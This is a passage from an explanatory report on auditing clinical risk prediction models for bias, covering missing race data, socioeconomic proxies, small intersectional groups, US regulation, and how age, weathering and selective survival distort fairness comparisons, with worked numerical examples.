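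Many studies have no data on race. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 highly cited papers on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19, and only 24 included race or ethnicity. One of the others assumed that everyone in its population was white. In a cardiovascular study with over 9 million patient records, more than 85% of patients either described themselves as white or did not report their ethnicity.

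Grouping patients of unknown race with white patients is risky because missing entries are rarely spread evenly. The Scottish SPARRA score, for example, lacked 11.5% of its ethnicity data, mostly for older people. Suppose 100 Black patients and 400 white patients die at a hospital, and staff didn't record race for 20 of those patients in each group. The 20 Black patients were mostly emergency cases, for whom the model worked badly, and it missed 12 of their deaths. The table shows the share of deaths missed under different ways of handling the missing entries.

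| Treatment of missing entries | Black patients | White patients | Race unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, if staff had recorded everyone | 40 of 100 (40%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | |
| Leave them out | 28 of 80 (35%) | 114 of 380 (30%) | |
| Count them as white | 28 of 80 (35%) | 132 of 420 (31%) | |
| Report them separately | 28 of 80 (35%) | 114 of 380 (30%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |

The true gap is 10 points. Leaving out people whose race is unrecorded halves the measured gap, and counting them as white reduces it to less than 4 points. The auditor can see the problem only if these people have a separate row, which shows that the model performs worst for them.

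### Socioeconomic status

American researchers often use insurance type as a stand-in for income. This works passably well below the age of 65, because having no insurance or being on Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, suggests poverty, while private cover usually comes with a job. But at 65 most Americans move to Medicare whatever their income, so a retired surgeon and a retired cleaner have the same insurance entry in their records. An auditor who compares Medicare patients with privately insured ones is mostly comparing older people with younger ones.

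Researchers look for older people who have both Medicare and Medicaid, called dual-eligible patients. Lloren and colleagues used full Medicaid coverage as their marker of poverty among patients aged 65 and over. Patients with this coverage made up 14.3% of admissions for heart attack, 18.7% for heart failure and 24.6% for pneumonia. After a heart attack, 21.7% of patients with full Medicaid returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 16.0% of other patients.

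Those percentages mean the odds of readmission were about 45% higher for dual-eligible patients. After Lloren and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses and the hospital, the odds were only 9% higher. Dual eligibility thus identifies people who are sicker as well as poorer, partly because some qualify only after nursing-home fees have used up their savings. It also misses people whose income is just above the limit and people who qualify but never apply. The eligibility rules differ from state to state.

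The other common approach is to estimate socioeconomic status from the patient's address. The crudest version assigns everyone the average income of their ZIP code, an area drawn for mail delivery that can contain tens of thousands of people. The Area Deprivation Index (ADI) combines 17 census measures of income, education, jobs and housing for much smaller areas, typically of 600 to 3,000 people. It can rate a poor neighbourhood in an expensive city as affluent because it gives so much weight to home values.

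England's Index of Multiple Deprivation works on a similar scale but combines seven kinds of deprivation, with income and employment weighted most heavily. One of the seven is health, which includes early deaths in the area. An auditor who sorts patients by this index to test a mortality model is therefore sorting them partly by the outcome the model predicts. A companion index counts only older people in low-income households, so it suits audits of old age better. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own indices, whose scores are not directly comparable with England's.

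All these scores describe a place, and the error comes from treating them as facts about a person. Suppose a model's FNR is 42% for patients on low incomes and 35% for everyone else, as in the earlier example. Among the patients who die, half of those from the most deprived neighbourhoods are on low incomes, compared with one in ten of those from elsewhere. The FNR is then 38.5% in the deprived neighbourhoods and 35.7% in the others, a gap of only 2.8 points. In general, if the neighbourhood has no effect of its own:

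gap between areas = gap between people × (share on low incomes in deprived areas − share elsewhere)

Here that is 7 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 2.8. If a fifth of the deaths come from deprived neighbourhoods, 44% of the low-income patients who die live elsewhere, and an audit by area counts them all as well off.

The same error affects comparisons by race. If Black residents of a neighbourhood are poorer than its white residents but everyone gets the same area score, some of the effect of income will look like an effect of race. But area scores can also capture differences that income misses, since people in a neighbourhood with few clinics may have sparse medical records whatever their income.

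The HOUSES index, developed by researchers at the Mayo Clinic, avoids part of this problem by scoring the home itself. It combines the property's value, floor area and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, taken from public property records linked to the patient's address, so two neighbours can get different scores. But the index has weaknesses in old age. A widow with a small pension may still own the large house where she raised her children, and a man who has moved in with his daughter gets the score of her house. A nursing home address gives little information about a resident's wealth. A Mayo Clinic study of dementia compares several SES measures. None of them is right for every older patient, so an audit is more convincing if it uses two and reports whether they agree.

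### What researchers check

Mahamadou and colleagues reviewed 73 studies, published between 2020 and 2024, that assessed the fairness of healthcare AI for different groups. Of these, 66 (90%) defined groups by demographic characteristics, nearly all of them protected by law, and 14 (19%) by a socioeconomic factor.

| Attribute | Studies (of 73) |
|---|---|
| Sex | 49 (67%) |
| Race or ethnicity | 47 (64%) |
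| Age | 26 (36%) |
| Insurance | 6 (8%) |
| Income | 5 (7%) |
| Education | 5 (7%) |

Age appears in barely a third of the studies, although it is the easiest of the three attributes to obtain. The review counted each attribute separately, so it doesn't show how many studies examined age together with race or income. So few studies used any measure of income that very few can have examined all three together. The sample also makes the field look more attentive to bias than it is, because the search covered only papers that mentioned "bias mitigation". Rountree and colleagues started from influential prediction models instead, and none of their 45 papers used a fairness metric, although some compared AUROCs between groups.

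### The dilemma over small groups

*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) argues that it is unclear at what point an auditor may stop adding intersections. It gives the example of a survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation, which together make 2,520 groups. A hospital can have the same problem with only age, race and deprivation. Four age bands, five racial categories and five levels of deprivation make 100 groups, so a hospital with 800 recorded deaths has an average of eight deaths in each.

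Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe the resulting dilemma. If auditors apply the ordinary measures to every group, the results for the smallest groups are meaningless. In a group with one death, the false negative rate can only be 0% or 100%. If auditors instead adjust for group size, as subgroup fairness does, they hold the model to a lower standard for people with rare combinations of traits. Himmelreich and colleagues regard the problem as both moral and statistical, since someone has to decide who bears the burden when there is too little data.

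They suggest using hypothesis tests. One test presumes that the model is fair to a group until the data show otherwise, and another presumes that it is unfair. Suppose the overall FNR is 30% and the hospital would call 40% or more in any group unfair. If a group has ten deaths, the first test finds the model unfair only if it misses at least six, and the second finds it fair only if it misses none or one. Both use the conventional 5% limit on the chance of wrongly rejecting the presumption. With two to five misses, neither test rejects its presumption. With 100 deaths, the undecided range is 32 to 38 misses, a much smaller share of the deaths.

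For very small groups, then, the choice of presumption largely determines the result. The pessimist's test seems the better fit for a tool that can deny people care, because the hospital has to gather evidence before it declares the tool safe for everyone. But it would fail a good model in almost every small group, and if the hospital responded by switching the model off for those patients, they might be worse off than before.

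Others have worked on the same problem, mostly without addressing this paper. Ferrara proposes one test for large groups and a Bayesian test for groups too small for the usual approximations. The Bayesian test combines the data with a starting assumption and gives a range of plausible values even for a handful of patients. This makes the uncertainty explicit, but in a tiny group the result depends heavily on the starting assumption. Neither test determines which groups to check.

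Auditors can also choose groups on moral and social grounds. *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness* (Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues, 2025) proposes ten principles for fairness work and recommends that auditors choose groups according to structural inequality, meaning lasting disadvantages that institutions produce. The philosopher Youjin Kong had already described a similar dilemma, in which auditors who keep adding attributes never finish, but those who stop leave room for the fairness gerrymandering that Kearns and colleagues warned about. Kong's *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022) criticises the field for equating fairness with equal rates across every combination of attributes. In a shorter version, *Unfairness in AI* (Blog of the APA, 2022), Kong argues that researchers should attend to how oppressions such as racism and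 ableism intersect, and not only to identity categories.

This approach gives an auditor a reason to check older Black patients on low incomes before checking patients by handedness, as one of the 73 studies did. But it finds only the failures that people already suspect. It might miss a model that does badly for a group with no history of disadvantage, perhaps because one clinic's records are in an unusual format.

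The Montreal AI Ethics Institute considers it arbitrary to let computational convenience set the limit, and wants a wider range of people involved. Mahamadou and colleagues tried something like this at Stanford Health Care. They held 28 interviews and focus groups with patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools, and asked whether any patients were more likely than others to be harmed. One of the tools predicts readmission within 30 days and helps to choose patients for a programme that supports older adults after they leave hospital. The participants identified 11 groups at risk, four of them for the readmission tool. Most of the 11 were defined by socioeconomic or clinical factors, which the published studies mostly ignore. Interviews like these produce a list of groups to check, and the hospital then needs data to find out whether the tool fails them. They are probably the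 most practical starting point for a single hospital, provided it writes the list down before looking at the results.

### What American law and reporting guidelines require

The law influences the choice too, because hospitals tend to check what they could be penalised for. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools" (section 92.210; Federal Register, 2024). These tools range from software to paper flowcharts for triage, according to the law firm Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

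Since May 2025, the 2024 rule has required hospitals, insurers and others to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use the listed characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. Most clinical prediction models use age, so the duty covers most of them. The rule also prohibits discrimination on any combination of the listed characteristics, which in principle includes being both old and Black. Income is not listed, so a hospital could comply without comparing rich and poor patients. The rule sets no minimum standard for error rates in any group.

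The rule was still in force in late 2026, but its future effect is uncertain. A federal court struck down its provisions on gender identity in October 2025, and HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the rest remains in force. In June 2026 HHS also said it would continue to enforce the protections on race and age. The American College of Radiology had warned earlier that reorganisation and changing priorities at HHS made its enforcement plans unclear.

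A month later, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact occurs when a practice unintentionally harms one group more than another, as most algorithmic bias does. The department will now treat a statistical gap only as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports that the change took effect immediately and without public consultation.

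The July announcement did not mention section 92.210, and age falls under a separate statute. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital whose model misses more Black patients by accident probably faces less legal risk than it did a year earlier. If so, some hospitals will have less reason to run the comparison.

Hospitals also depend on what developers disclose. An earlier federal rule required companies that sell certified health records software to provide a "model card" for predictive tools, which the California Attorney General (2026) compares to a nutrition label. The card must say whether a tool uses race, date of birth or data on patients' social circumstances, so on this point it covers more than Section 1557 does. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a proposal from the HHS office responsible for health IT, would have removed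 the model cards. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the final rule of October 2026 is much scaled back but keeps most of the proposal's core objectives. Hospitals would have to check the final text to see whether it keeps the model cards.

Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for reporting studies of clinical prediction models, researchers should give performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic ones. They should also describe anything they did about fairness and why, and explain whether they measured the outcome in the same way across groups. Researchers choose the subgroups and do not have to report on combined groups, so a paper could report results only by sex and by two age bands and still meet the standard. Rountree and colleagues searched for studies in November 2023,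 before the guideline appeared, so their finding that no study used fairness metrics is not evidence about whether the guideline works.

As federal requirements narrow, much of the choice of which groups to check falls to the hospitals that buy these models. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, Runquist (2026) argues that hospital leaders have the most direct leverage, and provides sample contract clauses and a checklist for auditing a tool before purchase. Runquist also proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that mainly serve poorer patients. These hospitals are the most likely to treat older people on low incomes, and they often have the fewest staff to run an audit.

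## How can age, race and poverty together distort a prediction?

An audit may find that a model misses more deaths among older Black patients on low incomes than in any other group, but that finding alone does not show the cause. The developers may have chosen the wrong outcome to predict, the patients' records may have gaps, or the formula may assume that each year of age adds the same risk for everybody. The cause matters because some of these faults compound when the three attributes coincide, while others only add together. Few studies examine all three attributes at once, so the evidence for a combined effect usually comes from putting together findings about one or two of them.

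### Predicting spending instead of illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined an American program that chose patients for extra care. Its algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict each patient's spending the next year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile of predicted spending and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

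The score predicted spending well. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, later care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of conditions. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, the Black share of patients put forward automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

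Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. Doctors had the final say over enrolment but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from picking at random among patients with the same score.

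The finding comes from one algorithm at one academic centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions. However, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. A new prediction target that combined cost with health reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

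Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of cover cannot explain the gap in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty may contribute, because poor patients may struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work, and Black patients are more likely to be poor. They suggest that race may also matter directly, through discrimination or mistrust, and cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when assigned a Black doctor. The study did not measure how much each factor contributes. It also provides little evidence about old age, because its patients' average age was 51 and fewer than three in ten had Medicare.

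We can only infer what spending would miss in an older person. An 82-year-old woman who cannot get to a clinic generates no spending on her undiagnosed heart failure. If her daughter washes and feeds her, the insurer pays nothing for that care either. But untreated illness often ends in an expensive emergency admission, and the Black patients in the study did have higher emergency and dialysis costs. Spending could therefore understate an older person's needs for years, then jump after the time when extra care would have helped most.

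Race and poverty can also together push a prediction below a threshold when neither would alone. Suppose a hospital flags patients with a predicted cost of $15,000 or more, and an older patient's illnesses would cost $20,000 to treat with good access to care. Suppose also that Black patients receive 15% less care than equally sick white patients, and that low income has the same effect. The predicted cost is then $17,000 for both a Black patient on a higher income and a white patient on a low income, and the hospital flags both. For a Black patient on a low income, it is 0.85 × 0.85 × $20,000 = $14,450, and the hospital does not flag her.

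The two shortfalls in this example total slightly less than their sum ($5,550 instead of $6,000), but the model misses only the patient in the combined group. For a patient whose care would cost $17,000, either shortfall alone lowers the prediction to $14,450, which is already below the threshold, so adding the second doesn't change the outcome. Errors that add up in the score can therefore produce a super-additive or a less than additive false negative rate (FNR), depending on how many patients lie just above the threshold. Age matters here because it brings patients near the threshold. A 40-year-old whose illnesses would cost $5,000 is far below it with or without the shortfalls.

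### Gaps in the record

Many models treat a missing diagnosis as the absence of the disease, so a man with diabetes who has never had a blood test gets the same score as a man without diabetes. Some models also use signs of contact with doctors as predictors. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These are irrelevant to stroke but show that a person uses health care a lot, so the model may work differently for people who use it little.

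Researchers at the Mayo Clinic tested two models for this problem. The models predict whether a child with asthma will have a serious flare-up within a year, and the researchers used the HOUSES index of housing to identify the poorer children. Their main measure was the balanced error rate, the average of the FNR and the false positive rate. For the simpler model it was 53% in the poorer children and 39% in the others, a ratio of 1.35. The ratio for the other model was 1.25. Missed flare-ups accounted for most of the difference. The simpler model missed 5 of 8 among the poorer children and 12 of 29 among the rest.

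The poorer children also had less complete records. In the data the researchers used to build the models, asthma severity was missing for 9 of the 22 poorer children (41%) and 24 of the 102 others (24%). *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* (Razzano, 2026), a review of 17 studies of low-income American patients, gives these percentages as the shares of children with missing records, but they refer only to asthma severity. The gap was wider for smoking status (73% missing against 38%) and very small for routine check-ups (14% against 12%).

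Poorer children had worse predictions and less complete records, but the study does not show that the incomplete records caused the worse predictions. None of the simpler model's five inputs, which include earlier flare-ups and medication, was among the seven items whose completeness the researchers compared. There were also only eight flare-ups among the poorer children, so catching one more would have lowered the false negative rate (FNR) by 12.5 percentage points.

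Other studies have not found the same pattern. In *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, models that predict childhood obesity from health records performed slightly better for African American children and for those on Medicaid than for children overall. One of the studies in Razzano's review built a model to find adults with several chronic conditions who were short of food, money or secure housing. The model performed about equally well across racial groups, although not very well for anyone (AUROC 0.68). Thin records are a plausible cause of bias, but the evidence that they cause it in general is weak.

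The asthma study concerns children, most of whom have one main illness. Older patients often have several, so more can be missing from their records. Suppose a model adds one point per recorded condition, and doctors have recorded 90% of the conditions of better-off patients and 70% of those of poorer patients. Among patients with one condition each, poorer patients score 0.2 points lower on average. Among patients with six, they score 1.2 points lower. The gap grows with the number of illnesses, and so with age, even though the recording rates stay the same. It would be wider still among Black patients if they have more illnesses at a given age.

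Older people also see doctors more often, and in the United States Medicare makes access to care more equal from age 65. Together, these could narrow the difference in recording rates enough to cancel the effect. Only data on older patients can show whether they do.

### Earlier illness and selective survival

Nearly every mortality model uses age, usually with one coefficient that adds the same amount to the score for each extra year. This works if a year of age has the same effect on everyone's risk, but the public health researcher Arline Geronimus gave a reason to doubt that. According to *Accelerated biological aging*, a 2026 review, she noticed that African American babies were more likely to survive if their mothers were teenagers, and that their chances fell steeply as the mother's age rose. In the general population, the safest maternal age is the mid-twenties. Geronimus proposed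 that years of hardship and discrimination wear the body down, a process called weathering, so that disadvantaged people become ill at younger ages than others.

Measurements of the body support the idea only in part:

- Geronimus and colleagues estimated that Black women aged 49 to 55 were biologically 7.5 years older than white women, and that stress and poverty accounted for 27% of the difference. The estimate, which *COVID-19 in the United States as affective frame* quotes, comes from telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, which shorten as cells divide.
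- Archibald, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Race Differences in Allostatic Load Among Black and White Men*, used national survey data on more than 55,000 men. Allostatic load is a score for accumulated strain on the body. Black men had higher odds of a high score, by 19% at ages 25–44 and 14% at ages 45–64.
- Needham, Gladish and colleagues (2025), in *Racial and ethnic differences in epigenetic aging*, applied 13 measures of biological age, which use chemical marks on DNA, to 2,402 Americans aged 50 to 84. Black respondents were older than white respondents on three of the four measures that developers had trained on physical health, by 1.3 and 2.0 years on two of them. They were younger on six of the seven that developers had trained to predict calendar age.

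Needham and colleagues also estimated telomere length from DNA and found that it was shorter in white respondents, the opposite of what the 7.5-year figure implies. The measures trained on health predict disease better, and most of them point towards weathering. But their developers mainly used samples from white people, so the measures may not mean the same thing in Black people. *Employment trajectories and biological aging* cites a systematic review that found evidence of weathering across many outcomes, including high blood pressure, stroke and length of life, which seems stronger evidence than any single measure of biological age.

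A rival account holds that old age narrows the gap. *How does it all end?* describes two ways this could happen. The first is age as a leveller, where the advantage of rich people may shrink over time because they age too. The second is selective survival. If a group has high death rates throughout life, its frailest members die early, so those who reach 80 are unusually hardy.

Selective survival can hide a difference in risk. In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each contain 1,000 people aged 50, half of them frail and half robust.

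| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Frail people who reach 80 | 250 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| Robust people who reach 80 | 400 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Frail share of the survivors | 38% | 25% |
| Yearly risk of death at 80, frail | 20% | 24% |
| Yearly risk of death at 80, robust | 5% | 6% |
| Average risk at 80 | 10.8% | 10.5% |

Both frail and robust people have a higher risk in group B than in group A. But the average risk at 80 is slightly lower in group B, because fewer of its frail members are still alive. A model that uses only age would predict about 11% for both groups and look well calibrated. A model that also included frailty and used group A's risks would underestimate the risk of every 80-year-old in group B.

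Researchers disagree about whether the racial gap in health narrows with age. *Assessing Measurement Invariance in Allostatic Load between Black and White Adolescents* reports that among adults the racial gap in allostatic load appears at all ages and that socioeconomic status does not fully explain it, which is evidence against narrowing. But studies of 80-year-olds include only people who survived to that age, which can affect the gap they measure.

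Selection also affects the data that developers use. Reeves, Elliott and colleagues (2022), in *AGE AT CARDIO-METABOLIC DISEASE ONSET IN A COHORT OF MIDLIFE WOMEN*, point out that studies of ageing recruit people before most of them fall ill, and usually base the recruitment age on when white people tend to fall ill. If weathering has already made more Black women ill by that age, the study leaves those women out. A risk model built on the remaining women would underestimate Black women's risk.

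Suppose a model uses only age to predict death within six months, and the predicted odds double with every ten years of age. It fits white patients, who make up most of its data. The table compares its predictions with two made-up versions of the true risk for Black patients on low incomes. In one, weathering adds five years to their effective age at every age. In the other, it adds eight years at age 60 and three fewer years with each later decade.

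| Age | Predicted risk | True risk, constant gap | True risk, shrinking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| 70 | 10% | 13% | 13% |
| 80 | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| 90 | 30% | 37% | 28% |

If the gap is the same at every age, developers can correct the model by adding a fixed amount to the score of every patient in the group. If the gap shrinks with age, that correction would make predictions for 90-year-olds too high, so the group needs its own age coefficient. A shrinking gap also means the uncorrected model does most harm to poor Black patients in their sixties, and an audit that pools everyone over 65 would average them with older patients for whom it works well. Weathering therefore makes the combined effect of race, poverty and age larger than the sum of their separate effects until some point in later life, after which selective survival may undo this. This evidence shows that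 model errors are likely and gives some idea of where to look, but it does not measure them.

### Why models rank older patients less well

Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models*, tested CHARGE-AF, a score that predicts atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. They measured how well it ranks patients with the c-index, a version of the AUROC for outcomes that happen over time. In their largest dataset, of 4.75 million American patients, the c-index fell from 0.72 at ages 45–54 to 0.57 at ages 85–90, not much better than guessing.

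The predictions also became too spread out at older ages. A calibration slope of 1 means that differences between patients' scores match the differences in their actual risk. The slope was 1.22 in the youngest group and 0.42 in the oldest. At ages 85–90, two patients whose scores implied a fourfold difference in risk actually differed by a factor of about 1.8.

Part of this comes from comparing people of similar age. Age is one of the strongest predictors of atrial fibrillation, so it is easy to rank an 85-year-old above a 50-year-old, but within a band of a few years the score has to rely on its other inputs. Kartoun and colleagues also suggest that older people differ less from one another in risk. Many people over 85 may also die before they can develop atrial fibrillation, and the main dataset had no dates of death. The patients with the highest scores are often the sickest, so their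 deaths would make the score look worse than it is. If poorer patients die earlier, the distortion would be greater for them.

Old age seems to weaken a model's ranking of patients by risk, adding to the other causes of distortion without interacting with them. The c-index, which measures this ranking, differed little between Black and white patients, but error rates at a fixed threshold differed more. CHARGE-AF adds points for white race because white people are more likely to develop atrial fibrillation. At ages 75–84, with a threshold of 5% risk over five years, the false negative rate was 17 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients.

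A second score in the study, the Pooled Cohort Equations, predicts heart attack and stroke and has separate formulas for Black and white people. Unlike the first score, it had a lower FNR for Black patients than for white patients. The gap was 24 points at ages 50–59 but almost zero at 70–79. It probably shrinks because most people in their seventies have a ten-year risk above the 7.5% threshold, so the score flags nearly all of them. A racial gap in the FNR can appear only at ages where patients' scores fall on both sides of the threshold, so a single FNR for Black patients of all ages depends heavily on how old they are. The study could not include poverty in the comparison because two of its three datasets had no information on it.

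### When neighbourhood poverty predicts for only one racial group

Developers sometimes add a measure of deprivation to a model to stop it underestimating the risk of poor patients. A single coefficient for deprivation assumes that deprivation has the same effect on everyone. Two studies found that the benefit of adding the measure depended on race, but they disagreed about which racial group benefited.

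Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race*, studied 2,393 people aged 50 to 80 who had a screening colonoscopy in or around Cleveland, Ohio. Doctors found bowel cancer or an advanced precancerous growth in 171. Among white patients, a model without the Area Deprivation Index overestimated the risk in the least deprived neighbourhoods and underestimated it in the most deprived ones. Adding the index corrected this and raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.70, but it made little difference among Black patients.

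In a model for both groups together, each 10 points of ADI raised the odds by only 7%, which was not statistically significant. A developer who saw only that result would probably drop the index. Among white patients alone, each 10 points raised the odds by 24%. For a white patient whose neighbourhood scores 20 points above average and whose risk would otherwise be 6%, the predicted risk is 8.9% using the estimate from white patients and 6.8% using the combined estimate.

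In the heart-failure study, researchers trained machine learning models to predict death in hospital, using data on 123,634 patients from an American registry of hospital admissions. Of these patients, 19% were Black. Adding social conditions in the patient's ZIP code to the clinical data improved the predictions for Black patients but not for the others. One measure of the change, the net reclassification improvement, was 0.22 for Black patients on a scale from −2 to 2, with a confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.30. It is the share of patients whose predicted risk moved in the right direction minus the share whose risk moved in the wrong direction, calculated separately for those who died and those who survived and then added together.

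Chance could easily explain the racial difference in the colorectal study, which had only 92 cases among white patients and 79 among Black patients. The odds ratio for 10 points of ADI was 1.24 in white patients (interval 1.03 to 1.50) and 1.07 in Black patients (0.89 to 1.28). Only the first is statistically significant, but the two are not significantly different from each other. Their ratio is 1.16, with an interval of roughly 0.89 to 1.51, so the data are compatible with no difference. Sun and colleagues also had too few patients to test the models on new people, so the reported gain in AUROC is probably too large.

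Chance is unlikely to explain the heart-failure result. The group in which the social factors did not help had more than four times as many patients, so a useful effect would have been easier to detect there.

If both results are real, the groups' different levels of deprivation might explain them. The average ADI in Cleveland was 28 for white patients and 53 for Black patients. Deprivation may raise risk up to some level and make little difference beyond it. A straight-line effect would then fit the white patients but miss the pattern in the Black patients. Sun and colleagues did find that risk among Black patients was highest in the second-lowest quarter of deprivation, although with 79 cases that could also be noise. Everyone in the study had also come for screening, and people from very deprived areas who do so may be unusual.

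Unlike a neighbourhood score in one city, a ZIP code in a national registry may indicate which hospital the patient went to, and so the quality of care. This information would matter more for predicting death during a hospital stay than for predicting a growth that takes years to develop. It would improve predictions for Black patients in particular if the hospitals treating them vary more in quality than those treating other patients, but the study did not test this.

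The patients also differed in age, averaging 58 in the colorectal study and 71 in the heart-failure study. If weathering and selective survival change how deprivation affects Black patients between those ages, both results could be correct, each for its own age group. Neither study reported whether the effect of deprivation changed with age.

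## How do differences in age change comparisons by race and income?

Black Americans and people on low incomes tend to become seriously ill and die at younger ages than other people, for reasons that include weathering, the earlier decline in health caused by long-term social and economic disadvantage. A hospital that compares its model's errors by race or income is therefore also comparing younger patients with older ones. Because models usually work better at some ages than at others, the comparison can show a gap between groups even when the model works equally well for patients of the same age in each group. It can also hide a gap that exists at every age.

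A group's false negative rate (FNR) is an average of its FNRs at each age, and each age counts in proportion to the group's events at that age:

group's FNR = sum over all age bands of (share of the group's events in the band × FNR in the band)

In a mortality model the events are deaths, so the weights depend on the ages at which members of the group die, not on the ages of everyone the hospital admits. For the false positive rate (FPR), the weights are the shares of the group's survivors in each age band.

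### How age can create a gap or hide one

Suppose a mortality model misses 60% of deaths among patients under 65 and 30% among patients 65 and over, and that these rates are the same for Black and white patients. Suppose also that half of the Black patients who die are under 65, compared with a fifth of the white patients. The model would then miss 45% of deaths among Black patients and 36% among white patients, solely because of the difference in age.

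| | Share of deaths under 65 | FNR under 65 | FNR from 65 | FNR at all ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 50% | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| White patients | 20% | 60% | 30% | 36% |

The audit finds a gap of 9 percentage points, although the model is equally likely to miss a Black patient and a white patient of the same age.

The opposite can happen if a model performs worse for older patients, as a heart attack model might, because older people are less likely to report chest pain. In the next example, the false negative rate (FNR) is 5 percentage points higher for Black patients in both age bands, and 60% of their events occur before age 65.

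| | Share of events under 65 | FNR under 65 | FNR from 65 | FNR at all ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 60% | 25% | 40% | 31% |
| White patients | 20% | 20% | 35% | 32% |

In this audit, the model appears to work slightly better for Black patients, even though it works worse for them at each age. This is because most of their events occur at the ages where the model misses the smallest share of events.

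Standardisation, the usual remedy, applies the same age weights to both groups. With the white patients' weights, the FNR in the first example is 36% for both races, so the gap disappears. In the second example, it is 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 40 = 37% for Black patients and 32% for white patients, which recovers the 5-point gap.

An auditor can also use the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition to split the raw gap into two parts. In the second example, Black patients would have an FNR of 26% if the model worked as well for them at each age as it does for white patients. That is 6 points below the white figure, solely because of the difference in ages. Their higher FNR at each age adds 5 points, which leaves the raw gap of −1. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) warns that more flexible versions of the method, which divide a gap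 among many patient characteristics, can attribute part of the gap to the wrong one if the way they break up the prediction depends on who is in the population.

When the racial gap varies with age, the standardised gap depends on which group's age distribution supplies the weights. Suppose the FNR is 15 points higher for Black patients than for white patients under 65, and equal for the two groups from 65. If 20% of white events and 60% of Black events occur under 65, the standardised gap is 3 points with the white weights and 9 points with the Black weights. The Black weights seem better for an audit, because the gap they give is the number of extra Black patients the model would catch, 9 in every 100 with the outcome, if it worked as well for them as for white patients of the same age. The white weights mostly reflect the very old, whereas the previous section gave reasons to expect the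 worst errors among poor Black patients in their sixties.

### Why limiting the comparison to older patients is not enough

Comparing only patients over 65 does not solve the problem, because the FNR also varies with age within that group. In the earlier table of older patients, the FNR was 35% overall but fell from 60% at ages 65–74 to 40% at 75–84 and 15% from 85. If the deaths of older Black patients were split 50%, 30% and 20% across these bands, instead of 25%, 35% and 40%, their FNR would be 45% even with the same rates at every age. The 10-point gap between older Black patients and older patients in general would come entirely from the different age distribution of their deaths.

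Age can also make the effects of race and poverty look super-additive when they are not. This can happen with the model that misses 60% of deaths among patients under age 65 and 30% among those aged 65 or older, regardless of race and income.

| | Share of deaths under 65 | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| White patients, higher income | 20% | 36% |
| Black patients, higher income | 30% | 39% |
| White patients, low income | 40% | 42% |
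| Black patients, low income | 60% | 48% |

Adding the separate race and income gaps gives an expected FNR of 36 + 3 + 6 = 45% for the last group, 3 points below its actual FNR. In this example, the extra 3 points arise only because more poor Black patients die young, but an auditor could easily conclude that the model has a special problem with this group. Standardising the combined groups by age would show that age explains the excess, but it requires enough deaths in each group and age band.

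### A mortality model that missed more Black patients

Teeple and colleagues tested a palliative care model like the one in the earlier examples, with the same 30% threshold, on the records of 41,327 adults admitted in 2017. The FNR was 43.3% for Black patients and 38.4% for non-Hispanic white patients, a difference of 4.9 points (interval 2.3 to 7.8). The FPR was 6 points lower for Black patients. Because most patients survive, the lower FPR outweighed the higher FNR, and overall accuracy was higher for Black patients. The model would therefore have seemed better for them in an audit of accuracy alone.

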